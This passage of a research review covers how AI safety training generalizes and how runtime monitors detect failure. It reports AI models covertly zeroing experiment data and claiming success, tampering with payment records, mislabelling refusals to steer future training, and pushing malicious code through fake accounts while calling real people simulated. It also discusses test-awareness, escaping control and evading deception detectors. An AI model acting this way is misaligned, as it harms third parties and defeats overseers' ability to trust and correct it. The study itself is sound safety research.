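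| Li, Wichers and colleagues | Documents explaining a model spec | Chats that follow it | Large gain on agentic tests |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Conversations with rewards for good conduct | None in the main comparison | Gain on 44 of 53 varied tests |
| Baines and colleagues | Documents setting out a charter | Examples, a few of them conflicting | Gain mostly lost |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Anthropic's main figures come from three similar scenarios, while OpenAI averaged over a wider range of tests and found little effect. Blackmail was one of the few chat tests on which OpenAI's aligned documents clearly helped, so the two results agree there. Tice and colleagues used questions with two fixed answers, which resemble the documents much more than an agent's work does.

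The data and the later training probably matter too. OpenAI used stories and articles about AIs in general, with no later training in good conduct. Li, Wichers and colleagues got their large gains only when chat examples followed the documents, which suggests that documents work better when later training teaches the model how to act on them. Anthropic's documents did help after only generic chat training, but they were about Claude's own constitution and intended character. Rewards may also generalise further than documents. Rewarding good health advice reduced cheating on impossible coding tasks, while the documents produced no clear benefit on agentic tests that included such tasks.

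This explanation is tentative because the studies differ in several ways at once. To find out which difference matters most, researchers would have to train copies of the same model on each kind of data at each stage, and give them all the same tests.

### Predicting what else the training will change

Developers want to know before training which other behaviours a set of examples will affect. Two studies from 2026 try to predict this from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

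Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied harmful training. Emergent misalignment is the finding that a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to misbehave much more widely. Before such training, they recorded the model's activations on the training prompts and averaged them. For each of 822 test prompts, they then calculated

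distance = 1 − cos(activation for the test prompt, average activation for the training prompts).

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of numbers point in the same direction, so similar prompts are a small distance apart. After the harmful training, another model scored each answer for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to produce more harmful answers. Before the training, it was only −0.07.

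The form of the training examples also affected misalignment. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. A model that learned a lesson in one format may not apply it fully in another, which is relevant to the gap between chat and agents.

However, distance is less useful for a single prompt than the correlation of −0.73 implies. The researchers reported the best-performing layer of each model and averaged harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, both of which can strengthen a correlation. When they only reworded the prompts, distance did not predict how harm would change, though a more detailed measure based on the activations' direction did. They did not test whether safety training spreads in the same way, although OpenAI's fading effect would fit that pattern.

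Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied desirable training. They trained models on one value at a time, such as honesty, and measured the effect on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. If a model's score for some value changes from a to a′, the effect is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises, and G = (a′ − a)/a if it falls.

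A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives G = 0.5, because it closes half the remaining gap. The best activation-based methods had a correlation of 0.45 with these effects, compared with 0.05 for the similarity of the values' written descriptions. Training a model on one value may therefore have little effect on another that sounds similar. Models trained on sets of values with similar activations also kept better to those values after the researchers inserted a contrary answer into the conversation (correlation 0.43).

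Correlations of this size could help a developer choose which side effects to test first, but they leave too much unexplained for the developer to skip the tests.

### Agentic failures found in summer 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four kinds of new failure, found by searching for them in simulated workplaces. Agents' better results on the old blackmail tests therefore did not mean that they had become safe in general.

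| Failure | Example | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, secretly replaced its data with zeros and reported success | 11 of 20 runs |
| Helping with fraud | GPT-5.5 replaced the record of a payment to a company's founder with a vague entry | Tampered with records in 13 of 20 runs |
| Deliberate mislabelling | Claude Mythos Preview labelled another model's refusal as compliance | 85.6% of labels |
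| Coaching a whistleblower | Claude Opus 4.5 gave a hesitant employee evidence and wording for a disclosure | No reliable count |

The mislabelling experiment shows most clearly why a model acted as it did. Claude models judged whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The AI had refused on moral grounds in every transcript, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers told the judges that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse. When the researchers reversed this stated consequence and left the transcripts unchanged, Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6% to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 74.4% to 3.3%. Several Claude models gave some false labels even when they could decline.

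The researchers looked for scenarios that would produce failures and adapted them to particular models, so the rates cannot be used to rank the models or to estimate how common such behaviour is in real use. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

These results bear on the dispute between Millidge and Soares about whether better judgement leads to better conduct. Better judgement would probably help in the fraud cases, since the models that helped generally did not mention the harm, and in another run GPT-5.5 noticed the problem and refused. In the sabotage and mislabelling cases, the models understood their instructions but disobeyed them for moral reasons. To avoid those failures, a model also has to learn to object openly and leave the decision to someone else. The original blackmail cases are closer to what Soares expects, since models often noted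 that their plan might count as blackmail and went ahead anyway.

Anthropic's training was meant to teach Claude to object openly, and its best instruction for generating near-copies called for this. The lesson seems to have carried over better to the blackmail case than to the labelling case. Training in ethical reasoning may also have made Claude more willing to act on its own moral views, but Lynch and colleagues did not compare models with and without it.

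### Whether reasons provide invariance or wider coverage

Explaining why an action is wrong might help a model in two ways. The model might learn to rely on a feature that stays the same across settings, such as whether an action deceives or coerces somebody, which would be a form of invariance. The safety behaviour should then hold even in very unfamiliar settings, as long as the reason still applies. Or the explanations might make the training data relevant to more situations, which would be wider coverage. In that case, the benefit should fade as situations become less like the training examples.

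The advice data is the best evidence for invariance, because a small number of chats about other people's problems changed what an agent did about its own. The transfer from health conversations to cheating in code also supports it. But Li, Wichers and colleagues tested the question more directly, with mixed results. To a set of five rules, they added either explanations of the values behind them or more detailed rules of the same total length. Both additions reduced misaligned behaviour, but explanations were better at preventing models from twisting a safety rule to justify harm. In one model, the rate of this behaviour fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with the detailed rules.

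Other findings fit the coverage explanation better. Unused tool descriptions helped, although they explained nothing. Rules without demonstrations carried over weakly in Baines and colleagues' tests, and OpenAI's documents had less effect further from their subject. Unlike invariant risk minimization, these methods also have no step meant to enforce invariance. Slutzky and colleagues' student models copied safe actions without seeing the rules behind them and did worse on new tasks, but that does not show that reasons would have made their behaviour invariant.

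The most plausible explanation at present is that including reasons in safety training makes it cover more situations, in a way that is hard to see from the text. Advice about a copyright dispute and an agent's chance to commit blackmail look unrelated, but a model may represent both as a conflict between a goal and a duty to other people. If so, the two would be close together inside the model, and the large effect of training on the advice would be less surprising. Researchers could check this by measuring the distance between the two in the model's activations.

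A stronger test would use cases in which the reason for a trained behaviour calls for the opposite behaviour. Suppose a model learns from many examples to keep medical information private, with the explanation that disclosure could harm the patient. In the test, a paramedic asks about an unconscious patient's allergies. A model that had learned only the pattern would refuse, while one that had learned the reason would answer.

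## From situations where mistakes are harmless to ones where they are not

Researchers can repeat a blackmail test as often as they like because the employee in it is fictional. A model that handles a real company's email may face the same choice, but its mistake would hurt somebody. In an essay on giving advanced AI systems safe motivations, Carlsmith examines the extreme case of this shift, a "dangerous input", where a system could succeed in escaping human control and safety depends on it declining to try. A milder form of the problem arises whenever a system gains the power to do serious harm.

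### Why nobody can fully rehearse this shift

The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers can test freely only where they can tolerate a failure.
2. Dangerous situations differ from the tested ones in ways that may change what the system does.
3. Developers cannot collect failures in dangerous situations beforehand and train on them, because a single failure might be irreversible.
4. Safety in those situations therefore rests on generalization from other situations.

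Carlsmith calls the problem of carrying safe behaviour from situations where mistakes are harmless to ones where they are not "generalization without room for mistakes". It is a severe case of generalizing to states outside the support of the training distribution, because a system that never tries to escape control and one that tries only when it would succeed behave identically in every safe test.

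The argument does not imply that failure is likely. Carlsmith is confident that a best friend would not commit murder if given the chance, although nobody has tested this. Engineers got the Moon landing right without a full rehearsal. Moreover, a system needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet.

Carlsmith thinks AI is a harder case for several reasons. People may be unable to judge complicated behaviour, or to produce good behaviour even where they can judge it. Some data can't be obtained, such as many examples of tasks that take months. A system might also deliberately mislead its testers, and its internal workings are hard to understand. As models become more capable, fewer situations remain safe for testing, because a network that safely contained one model may not contain a better hacker.

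### Whether a system can tell what is at stake

The second premise is not true of every system. If a robot responds only to body shape, a dummy is a good substitute for a person in a braking test, because the robot treats both alike. Stakes can change a system's behaviour only if the system can detect them. A language model often can, because it can read documents and web pages that indicate whether a situation is real, but it can also misread them.

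Developers can also wrongly believe that a model's mistakes are harmless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

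### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, AISI ran an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Its reasoning described the people it targeted as simulated. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

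*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined what would have stopped the attack. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulated copy of the incident or asked it directly about the attack.

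With about four factual clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it attacked no less often, and it continued in every run even with all 16. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs, which is still a high rate for an action that could hurt somebody.

These results bear on the dispute between Millidge and Soares. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This appears to support Soares, who expects good judgement to coexist with bad conduct.

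However, the models may not have applied that judgement during the task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. A direct question raises a consideration that might never come up during a long task. The gap also depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

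Mythos 5 also reasoned badly about the evidence. It often treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was invented, although many real programmers use them. In 12% of its answers, it cited dates in 2026 as evidence that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they could not check this because they lacked details of its training.

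Evidence of real stakes did not restrain the model, which is bad news for the argument about dangerous inputs. The good news is that behaviour is easier to discover in a simulation when it does not depend on the stakes. The replays were also simulated, so they cannot show what the model would do if it were certain that its target was real.

### When a model recognises the test

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to see how often they would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

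| Model | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
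| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two scores of 0% mean different things. GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because the attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same dispositions might go further.

A model's beliefs about the test can bias its score in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack because nobody could be hurt, and the test then overstates the danger. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% score is hard to interpret. But a model that thinks its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, and the test then understates the danger. The newer Claude models suspected this much more often than Mythos 5 did.

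According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behave well because of better training or because they recognise the tests. Järviniemi and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Opus 5.5 made no delivery attempt in 300 runs, but what we can conclude from this depends on how often it recognised the test. If the runs were independent and it never recognised the test, we could be 95% confident that it would attempt delivery in fewer than 1% of such situations. If it recognised the test in 90% of runs and always behaved well when it did, only the other 30 runs would be informative, and the upper limit would rise to about 10%.

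Researchers could discard the runs in which a model mentions a test, but its written reasoning may not reveal every suspicion. Mythos 5 said it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified it as an alignment test. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

Models also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a system card (a developer's safety report on a model) in which OpenAI reports a 0.76% rate of such reasoning in its internal use of models. They therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. This seems right, because a model that behaves badly whenever it believes a situation is fake will sometimes behave badly in a real one.

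### Raising the stakes in steps

The third premise is strictly true only of the most dangerous situations, because stakes come in degrees. A company could let an agent spend $10 without approval, then $100, then $1,000. It could recover from a failure at each level, learn from it and retrain the agent before raising the limit.

The AISI incident was an unintended intermediate step of this kind. It involved real people but caused no reported harm, and afterwards evaluators knew what to look for. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test for the same conduct, run before the model's public release, in which every action was simulated. GPT-6 Astra showed the conduct more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A test designed before the incident might not have covered it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues,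 April 2026) had reported no confirmed sabotage by four earlier models, but it tested them as coding assistants inside an AI company.

Carlsmith also sees the process as a series of leaps. Success at one level is some evidence that the method works, and a trustworthy system can help developers prepare for the next level. Carlsmith advises developers to increase a system's capabilities only in safe situations, and to test it again before giving it dangerous options. Otherwise its capabilities and options change at the same time, which makes its behaviour harder to predict.

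Raising the stakes in small steps works less well for a system whose behaviour changes at a threshold. An agent that would steal only sums above $1 million would have a perfect record when handling $100,000. Some powers also can't be introduced gradually, so an agent's first real chance to disable the system that monitors it may come all at once.

### How safe motivations might carry over

Carlsmith divides the problem into four tasks:

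1. Make the system follow instructions on safe inputs, and evaluate accurately whether it does.
2. Make sure that it is not faking this good behaviour to mislead its developers.
3. Make sure that it still follows instructions when it meets dangerous inputs.
4. Give it instructions that rule out attempts to escape control.

Carlsmith considers the fourth comparatively easy, because sabotage or escape would plainly violate most reasonable instructions. The AISI results suggest that the first is still unfinished, as several models exceeded the scope of their task even in simulation. Some failures there may be tolerable, because a model that cheats on a task will not necessarily try to seize power.

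Carlsmith seems to think the second task is the hardest, because a system that fakes good behaviour well enough will pass behavioural tests. Developers could offer the system a fake chance to escape that it believes is real. If this worked reliably, it would largely remove the original problem, because they could observe dangerous choices safely. But Carlsmith does not rely on it, because a system more intelligent than its testers would probably notice the deception, though tools that reveal or alter what a system believes might help.

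If the second task succeeds, the third becomes much easier to study. Carlsmith imagines a system that never meets fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, during training. The system must not press a button that would give it extra computing power, which would help with almost any task. Developers could also exclude fans of three other teams from training, then test whether the system leaves the button alone with each of those groups. If it does, there is little reason to expect it to behave differently with Dolphins fans.

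The comparison works because one group of fans is much like another. But a first real chance to seize power might differ from every safe situation in some important way, and nobody can set aside a safe test case for a difference they haven't thought of. So Carlsmith still worries about the third task even if the first two succeed. Giving people great power poses a similar problem, though people are better understood.

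### Training on the situations that matter

Developers could bring dangerous situations closer to a model's training data by training it directly on the important decisions. In generated scenarios, the model could have to decide whether to evade human control, what to do with sudden power, or whether to revise its own goals. Varying the setting, length and available tools would make it harder for the model to learn a response tied to one kind of scene. These scenarios might need to make up only a small share of training.

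The main objection is that training on scenarios that resemble the test spoils the test. When Anthropic trained a model on near-copies of its blackmail scenarios, the test results improved without a similar improvement elsewhere. A model might also learn to recognise the style of such scenarios and behave well only in response to it. Training for honesty might teach it to be honest only when somebody can check. And if the rest of its training rewards something else, a model that reasons well about its goals may eventually notice the conflict and resolve it the wrong way.

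More varied scenarios would partly answer this objection, but developers also need to keep some kinds of decision out of training altogether. Carlsmith draws a related distinction between training on a deception detector and using it only to validate the finished system. Training on the detector puts direct pressure on the system to evade it, much more than validation does.

Repeated validation can still select for a system that hides well. Suppose every version of a model is deceptive, and a detector has a 10% chance of missing each one, independently of the others. If developers discard each version that fails and try again, a deceptive version has a 65% chance of passing within the first ten tries. Developers who change the training method only to pass the check would have much the same problem. A failed check is more useful if developers first find out why the system failed, then test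 the new version on a kind of decision they have not used in earlier checks.

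## How a system could detect that its assumption has broken

Before release, developers cannot test a system in situations they have not thought of, but they can add a runtime monitor, a component that checks the system during use and raises an alarm when it seems to be failing or outside its training conditions. The alarm is useful only if it comes while the system can still stop or ask for help.

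### New inputs, changed relations and harm

A monitor could try to detect whether the current input is unlike those in training, whether the right response to an input has changed, or whether the system is about to cause harm. The answers can differ, as some possible cases at the warehouse show.

| Case | Is the input new? | Has the right response changed? | Is harm likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody paints the walls green | Yes | No | No |
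| A robot that uses rule V meets visitors without vests | Yes | No | Yes |
| A coating that looks like the old floor halves its grip | No | Yes | Yes |
| A coating that looks like the old floor doubles its grip | No | Yes | No |
| Rule V misses a person in a familiar scene at site A | No | No | Yes |

With better grip, the robot could brake later, but braking at the old distance is still safe.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for systems that learn by trial and error, calling a situation "out-of-distribution" does not identify what changed. The change could be in the starting states, what the system observes, how the world responds to its actions, what earns reward, or several of these at once. A detector that checks only for new inputs could raise a needless alarm about a change of paint and miss a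 slippery floor.

### What no monitor can detect without feedback

Suppose a monitor receives the training data and a stream of new inputs, but never the right responses to the new inputs. It might be operating in a stable world, where nothing has changed since training, or in a changed world, where every input is as common as before but the right response to some inputs is different.

1. The training data have the same distribution in both worlds, because the change came after training.
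2. The new inputs also have the same distribution, by assumption.
3. The monitor computes its alarm from these data alone, perhaps with some random numbers, so the chance of an alarm is the same in both worlds.

A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm in the stable world therefore has a 5% chance of detecting the change. An alarm that went off at random 5% of the time would do as well. More data would not help, however large the change. The same is true of systems that act, as long as what they observe after each action has the same distribution in both worlds. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues used a similar pair of worlds to show that a learner may be unable to find the right rule, but here the monitor cannot even detect that the old rule has become wrong.

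Feedback removes this limit. It can be any signal whose distribution changes when the assumption breaks, such as a correct label, a complaint, a near miss or a longer braking distance. If the right response has changed in 10% of cases, checking 29 random cases gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

At site C, the robot can detect the change without feedback because its inputs have changed. Rules S and V disagree in 12.4% of scenes at site A but in 82% at site C. Suppose a monitor checks 20 independent scenes and raises an alarm if the rules disagree in 8 or more. It would raise a false alarm about 0.2% of the time at site A, and it would almost always raise the alarm at site C.

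At site E, the aisles look exactly like those at A, but a fire exit opens onto one of them outside the camera's view. When somebody steps in front of the robot there, it should stop short of the exit, but it brakes at its usual distance and blocks the door. The two rules still disagree in 12.4% of scenes, the images match those from A, and the brakes work normally, so no analysis of the robot's observations can reveal the problem. The developer could learn of it from a floor plan, a complaint or a fire drill.

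### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A two-sample test checks whether two batches of data could come from the same distribution. One version trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as Ben-David and colleagues did with product reviews. If the classifier does better than chance on inputs held back from its training, the batches probably come from different distributions. The developer can estimate how much of its success could be luck by shuffling the "old" and "new" labels many times, training and testing the classifier again after each shuffle.

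The test assumes that the inputs in each batch are independent, but video frames are not, since a thousand frames from one minute may show a single scene. The test also needs a batch, so it cannot be run on just the scene in front of the robot now. With enough data it will detect the green paint, but it can miss a rare change that matters. If people start stepping out from behind racks in one case in 1,000, up from one in 10,000, a batch of 500 images has a 61% chance of containing no such person.

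Counting disagreements between S and V is a two-sample test on a single number. A change in the paint doesn't affect the count if it affects neither rule, so this test is more relevant to safety than one that responds to any difference in the images.

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold with a guaranteed error rate and can test single cases. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses it to build a warning system for robots. A person watches a robot's runs, possibly in simulation, and stops each run that becomes unsafe. The system stores the states where the person stopped a run and later warns when the robot comes too close to one of them.

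In simplified form, the system gives each of N stored unsafe states a score, such as its distance from the nearest other one, and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. Suppose the next unsafe state is exchangeable with the stored ones, meaning that every order of the N + 1 states is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank. If the system sets its warning threshold at the score with rank (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, it therefore catches the next unsafe state with probability at least 1 − ε. With 25 stored states and ε = 10%, the threshold is the 24th smallest score. With 25 states, the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 26, or about 4%, unless it warns everywhere. The guarantee holds even if the measure of distance is poor, but a poor measure causes more false alarms.

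Exchangeability generally fails after a distribution shift. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let d be this distance between the new case and the old ones. For independent cases, a general bound with n old cases is

error rate ≤ ε + [n/(n + 1)] × (2d − d²).

The term 2d − d² bounds the effect of swapping the new case with an old one. With ε = 5%, d = 0.1 and many old cases, the bound on the error rate is 5% + 19% = 24%. This holds even if conditions also varied among the old cases. If all the old cases came from one distribution, the error rate can rise by at most d, so the bound is 15%.

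Neither version of the bound helps much after a large shift. The change in how often S and V disagree shows that d is at least 0.696 between sites A and C, so even the tighter bound allows an error rate of about 75%. For Feldman and colleagues' warning system, d would have to be measured between unsafe states in the old conditions and unsafe states in the new ones, so a developer could estimate it only after the robot had reached unsafe states in the new conditions.

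### Abstaining and certifying

A system can respond confidently to a new input if every rule that fits its training data gives the same response. Suppose a robot should stop whenever a person is nearer than some fixed distance. In training, it was right to stop for everyone within 1 metre and to drive on for everyone beyond 3 metres, and nobody stood in between. Every cut-off that fits these data lies between 1 and 3 metres. Even if the robot had never met a person at half a metre, it could stop with confidence, because half a metre is below all these cut-offs. At 2 metres, some of the cut-offs would have it stop and others would have it drive on, so it should abstain and ask for help.

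*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee for learners that may abstain. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled new ones, which an adversary may have chosen. If the correct rule belongs to a class with bounded VC dimension, the learner makes few errors on the new examples and rarely abstains on examples like those in training. The guarantee doesn't limit how often the learner abstains on the new examples, so a robot that asks for help when it abstains might do so constantly at an unfamiliar site.

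The guarantee requires one rule in the class to be right in both training and use. If a slippery floor raises the right cut-off to 4 metres, the robot should stop for a person 3.5 metres away. But every cut-off that fits the training data lets it keep driving at that distance, so it drives on instead of abstaining. The ruler example also violates this requirement, because no single cut-off fits both the odd and the even marks.

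*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) describes a learner that tests the new data as a whole. It produces a rule and runs a test on the labelled old data and the unlabelled new data. If the data pass, the rule has a low error rate in the new conditions. If they fail, the developer gets no guarantee. The test must accept with high probability when the old and new inputs have the same distribution, so it can't reject everything.

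Because of this requirement, the certificate also depends on an assumption about the right responses. At site E the inputs match those from A, so the test should accept them even though the robot blocks a fire exit. In the simplest version of the theory, the assumption is that one rule in a known class is right in both places, which makes λ in a domain adaptation bound zero. Klivans and colleagues extend the theory to cases where no rule in the class is perfect, but no extension could detect a change that leaves the inputs the same.

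### Comparing predictions with outcomes

A system can get feedback without a person by measuring the results of its own actions. If the warehouse robot's wheel sensors record a stopping distance twice the predicted distance, something about the floor or the brakes has changed. One stop may reveal a coating that no camera image would show. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a similar component, a "safety wrapper" that checks whether a system's observed behaviour is consistent with what it learned.

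Comparing predictions with measurements can reveal a broken assumption only if the change affects something the system both predicts and measures. Even then, the mismatch may appear too late. In the Cruise accident, the spinning wheel triggered a stop only after the car had dragged the pedestrian.

A system's ordinary actions may also never reveal the change. A robot that seldom brakes hard could work on the slippery coating for weeks without detecting it. *GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota and colleagues, 2021) therefore has the system run small experiments. Its motivating example is an autopilot that has learned to land in many crosswinds. If an engine fails, the autopilot might mistake the effect for a strong crosswind and send more fuel to the engines. An experienced pilot might swing the aircraft's nose from side to side and infer from the poor response that an engine had failed.

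GalilAI works as follows:

1. The system estimates what kind of environment it is in and collects the most similar training environments. For example, a robot arm that cannot lift a block would collect environments with heavy blocks.
2. It searches for a sequence of actions whose results divide these environments and the new one into two well-separated groups.
3. If the new environment is alone in its group, the system concludes that something that stayed constant in training has changed. For the arm, this might be a broken motor that makes a light block seem heavy.

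In simulated robot tasks, GalilAI clearly outperformed a method that compares the predictions of neural networks. GalilAI assumes that causal factors such as weight and motor strength act independently, and that the system can compare the new results with those from its training environments. Experiments can also be dangerous, such as swinging an aircraft with a failed engine. In the warehouse, however, a robot could safely brake hard in an empty aisle every morning. This would reveal the slippery coating before anybody stepped out, but not the fire exit at site E.

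### The moved coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used it to study systems that learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the enemies but went past the coin to the right-hand wall. This happened less often when the researchers put the coin in a random place in more of the training levels.

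In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an agent could notice the change and ask for help from a second agent that had trained on levels with moved coins. Five detectors measured how uncertain the first agent was about its next action. Two others applied Deep SVDD, a method for finding unusual data, to the screen image or the agent's internal state.

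The agent did better with any of the seven detectors than with no help. But asking for help at random moments clearly worked better than using the five detectors based on uncertainty, and about as well as using the two based on Deep SVDD. With the uncertainty detectors, the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Random requests often came earlier, when help was still useful.

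To see whether better detection was possible, the researchers trained two more detectors directly on levels with moved coins, which a developer facing an unknown change could not do. Both did very well, but they requested help at different times. The detector given the screen image requested help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The detector given the agent's internal state requested help in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, and tended to do so near ledges.

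Trinh and colleagues suggest that the internal state did not represent the coin, because running to the right had been enough to earn the reward. If so, a monitor that reads only that state could not detect that the coin had moved. The evidence is indirect, because many coins were on ledges and the detector may have relied on the ledges instead.

Plaut reports a follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026) in which a single request gave the helper control for the rest of the level. Deep SVDD and a detector that used an ensemble of models did not beat an agent that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. The two best methods were to ask when the agent's most likely action had a low probability, and to ask with a fixed probability at every step, as the random agent in the earlier study had done.

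An agent that asks for help with a fixed probability at every step is more likely to have asked the longer it has been in a level. This works in CoinRun because reaching the wall does no harm. A warehouse robot that asked for help only after a long time without success might already have hit somebody. Plaut suggests changing the game so that the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal.

Plaut and colleagues suspect that the standard detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than they usually have to find. This also raises a safety concern, because a small part of an image, such as a bus's stop arm, can determine the right action.

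*CoinRun* (2023) reports a more successful approach. An agent kept learning, without reward information, on levels where the coin had been moved, and then collected the coin on 71.7% of new levels. This was a 16.2% improvement over a baseline, compared with 3.6% for a standard agent. Nothing in the new levels indicated that the coin was the goal, so the agent's success must have depended on the method's built-in preferences among possible goals, which can also favour the wrong goal.

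### How well robot monitors work

Robot monitors usually try to predict whether the robot will complete its task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that combines two checks and needs no examples of failure. The first, called STAC, compares the robot's successive plans where they overlap in time, since plans that keep changing suggest erratic behaviour. The second uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to judge whether the task is progressing, so it can catch a robot that consistently does the wrong thing.

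STAC has done poorly by itself in recent comparisons. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successful runs in which it raised no false alarm. Guessing scores 50%. STAC scored between 51% and 58% with three robot models in simulation and between 55% and 72% on three real tasks. These figures leave out Sentinel's check on progress, so they don't measure Sentinel as a whole.

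Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, measure progress from a robot model's internal activations. They label each moment t of a successful demonstration of length T with the share of time remaining, 1 − t/T, and fit a linear formula that predicts this share from the activations. In use, the monitor computes

score = predicted share remaining − (1 − t/μ),

where μ is the average length of a successful demonstration. Suppose μ is 100 steps. At step 60, the robot should have 40% of the task left. If the activations indicate 70%, the score is 0.3. An alarm goes off when the score exceeds a threshold.

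The probe was tested on 600 simulated runs of π0.5, a robot model that follows written instructions. Half of the runs failed. When a failed run was paired with a successful one, the failed run had the higher score in 91% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The table shows how many failures each monitor had caught by different points in the run, with false alarms in 5% of successful runs. The average alarm times come from separately chosen thresholds.

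| Monitor | Caught by halfway | Caught by three quarters | Caught by the end | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 19% | 54% | 64% | 60% of the run |
| SAFE-MLP | 8% | 41% | 77% | 75% of the run |
| SAFE-LSTM | 37% | 59% | 72% | 53% of the run |
| Robometer, retrained for these tasks | 34% | 62% | 72% | 56% of the run |

The two SAFE monitors also read internal activations, but they learned from examples of failure. Robometer estimates progress from images with a separate four-billion-parameter model. By the end of the run, the probe did almost as well as these monitors, with only about 2,000 parameters and no failures in its training data. But it missed more than a third of failures, and most of its alarms came in the second half of the run.

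False alarms would also be a larger problem in practice than in these tests. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs fail. A monitor that catches 64% of failures and flags 5% of successful runs would raise about 6 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so only about one alarm in nine would indicate a real failure.

Progress on the task does not indicate safety either. A robot that drives towards a person on schedule gets a low alarm score, while one that waits for somebody to pass falls behind schedule and can cause an alarm. An agent that runs steadily past the coin to the wall might also appear to make normal progress. To detect harm, developers would need to define and label harmful outcomes, as Feldman and colleagues did by asking a person to stop unsafe runs.

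ReAP, Liu and colleagues' own monitor, is designed to give earlier warnings by predicting the outcome of proposed actions. One part estimates risk from the current camera image. The other predicts how the system's internal description of the scene will change after the proposed actions, and estimates the risk of the result. Either part can raise an alarm. Across four combinations of robot model and simulated tasks, ReAP averaged 80% balanced accuracy. On average, it detected failures 41% of the way through a failed run, with missed failures counted as 100%.

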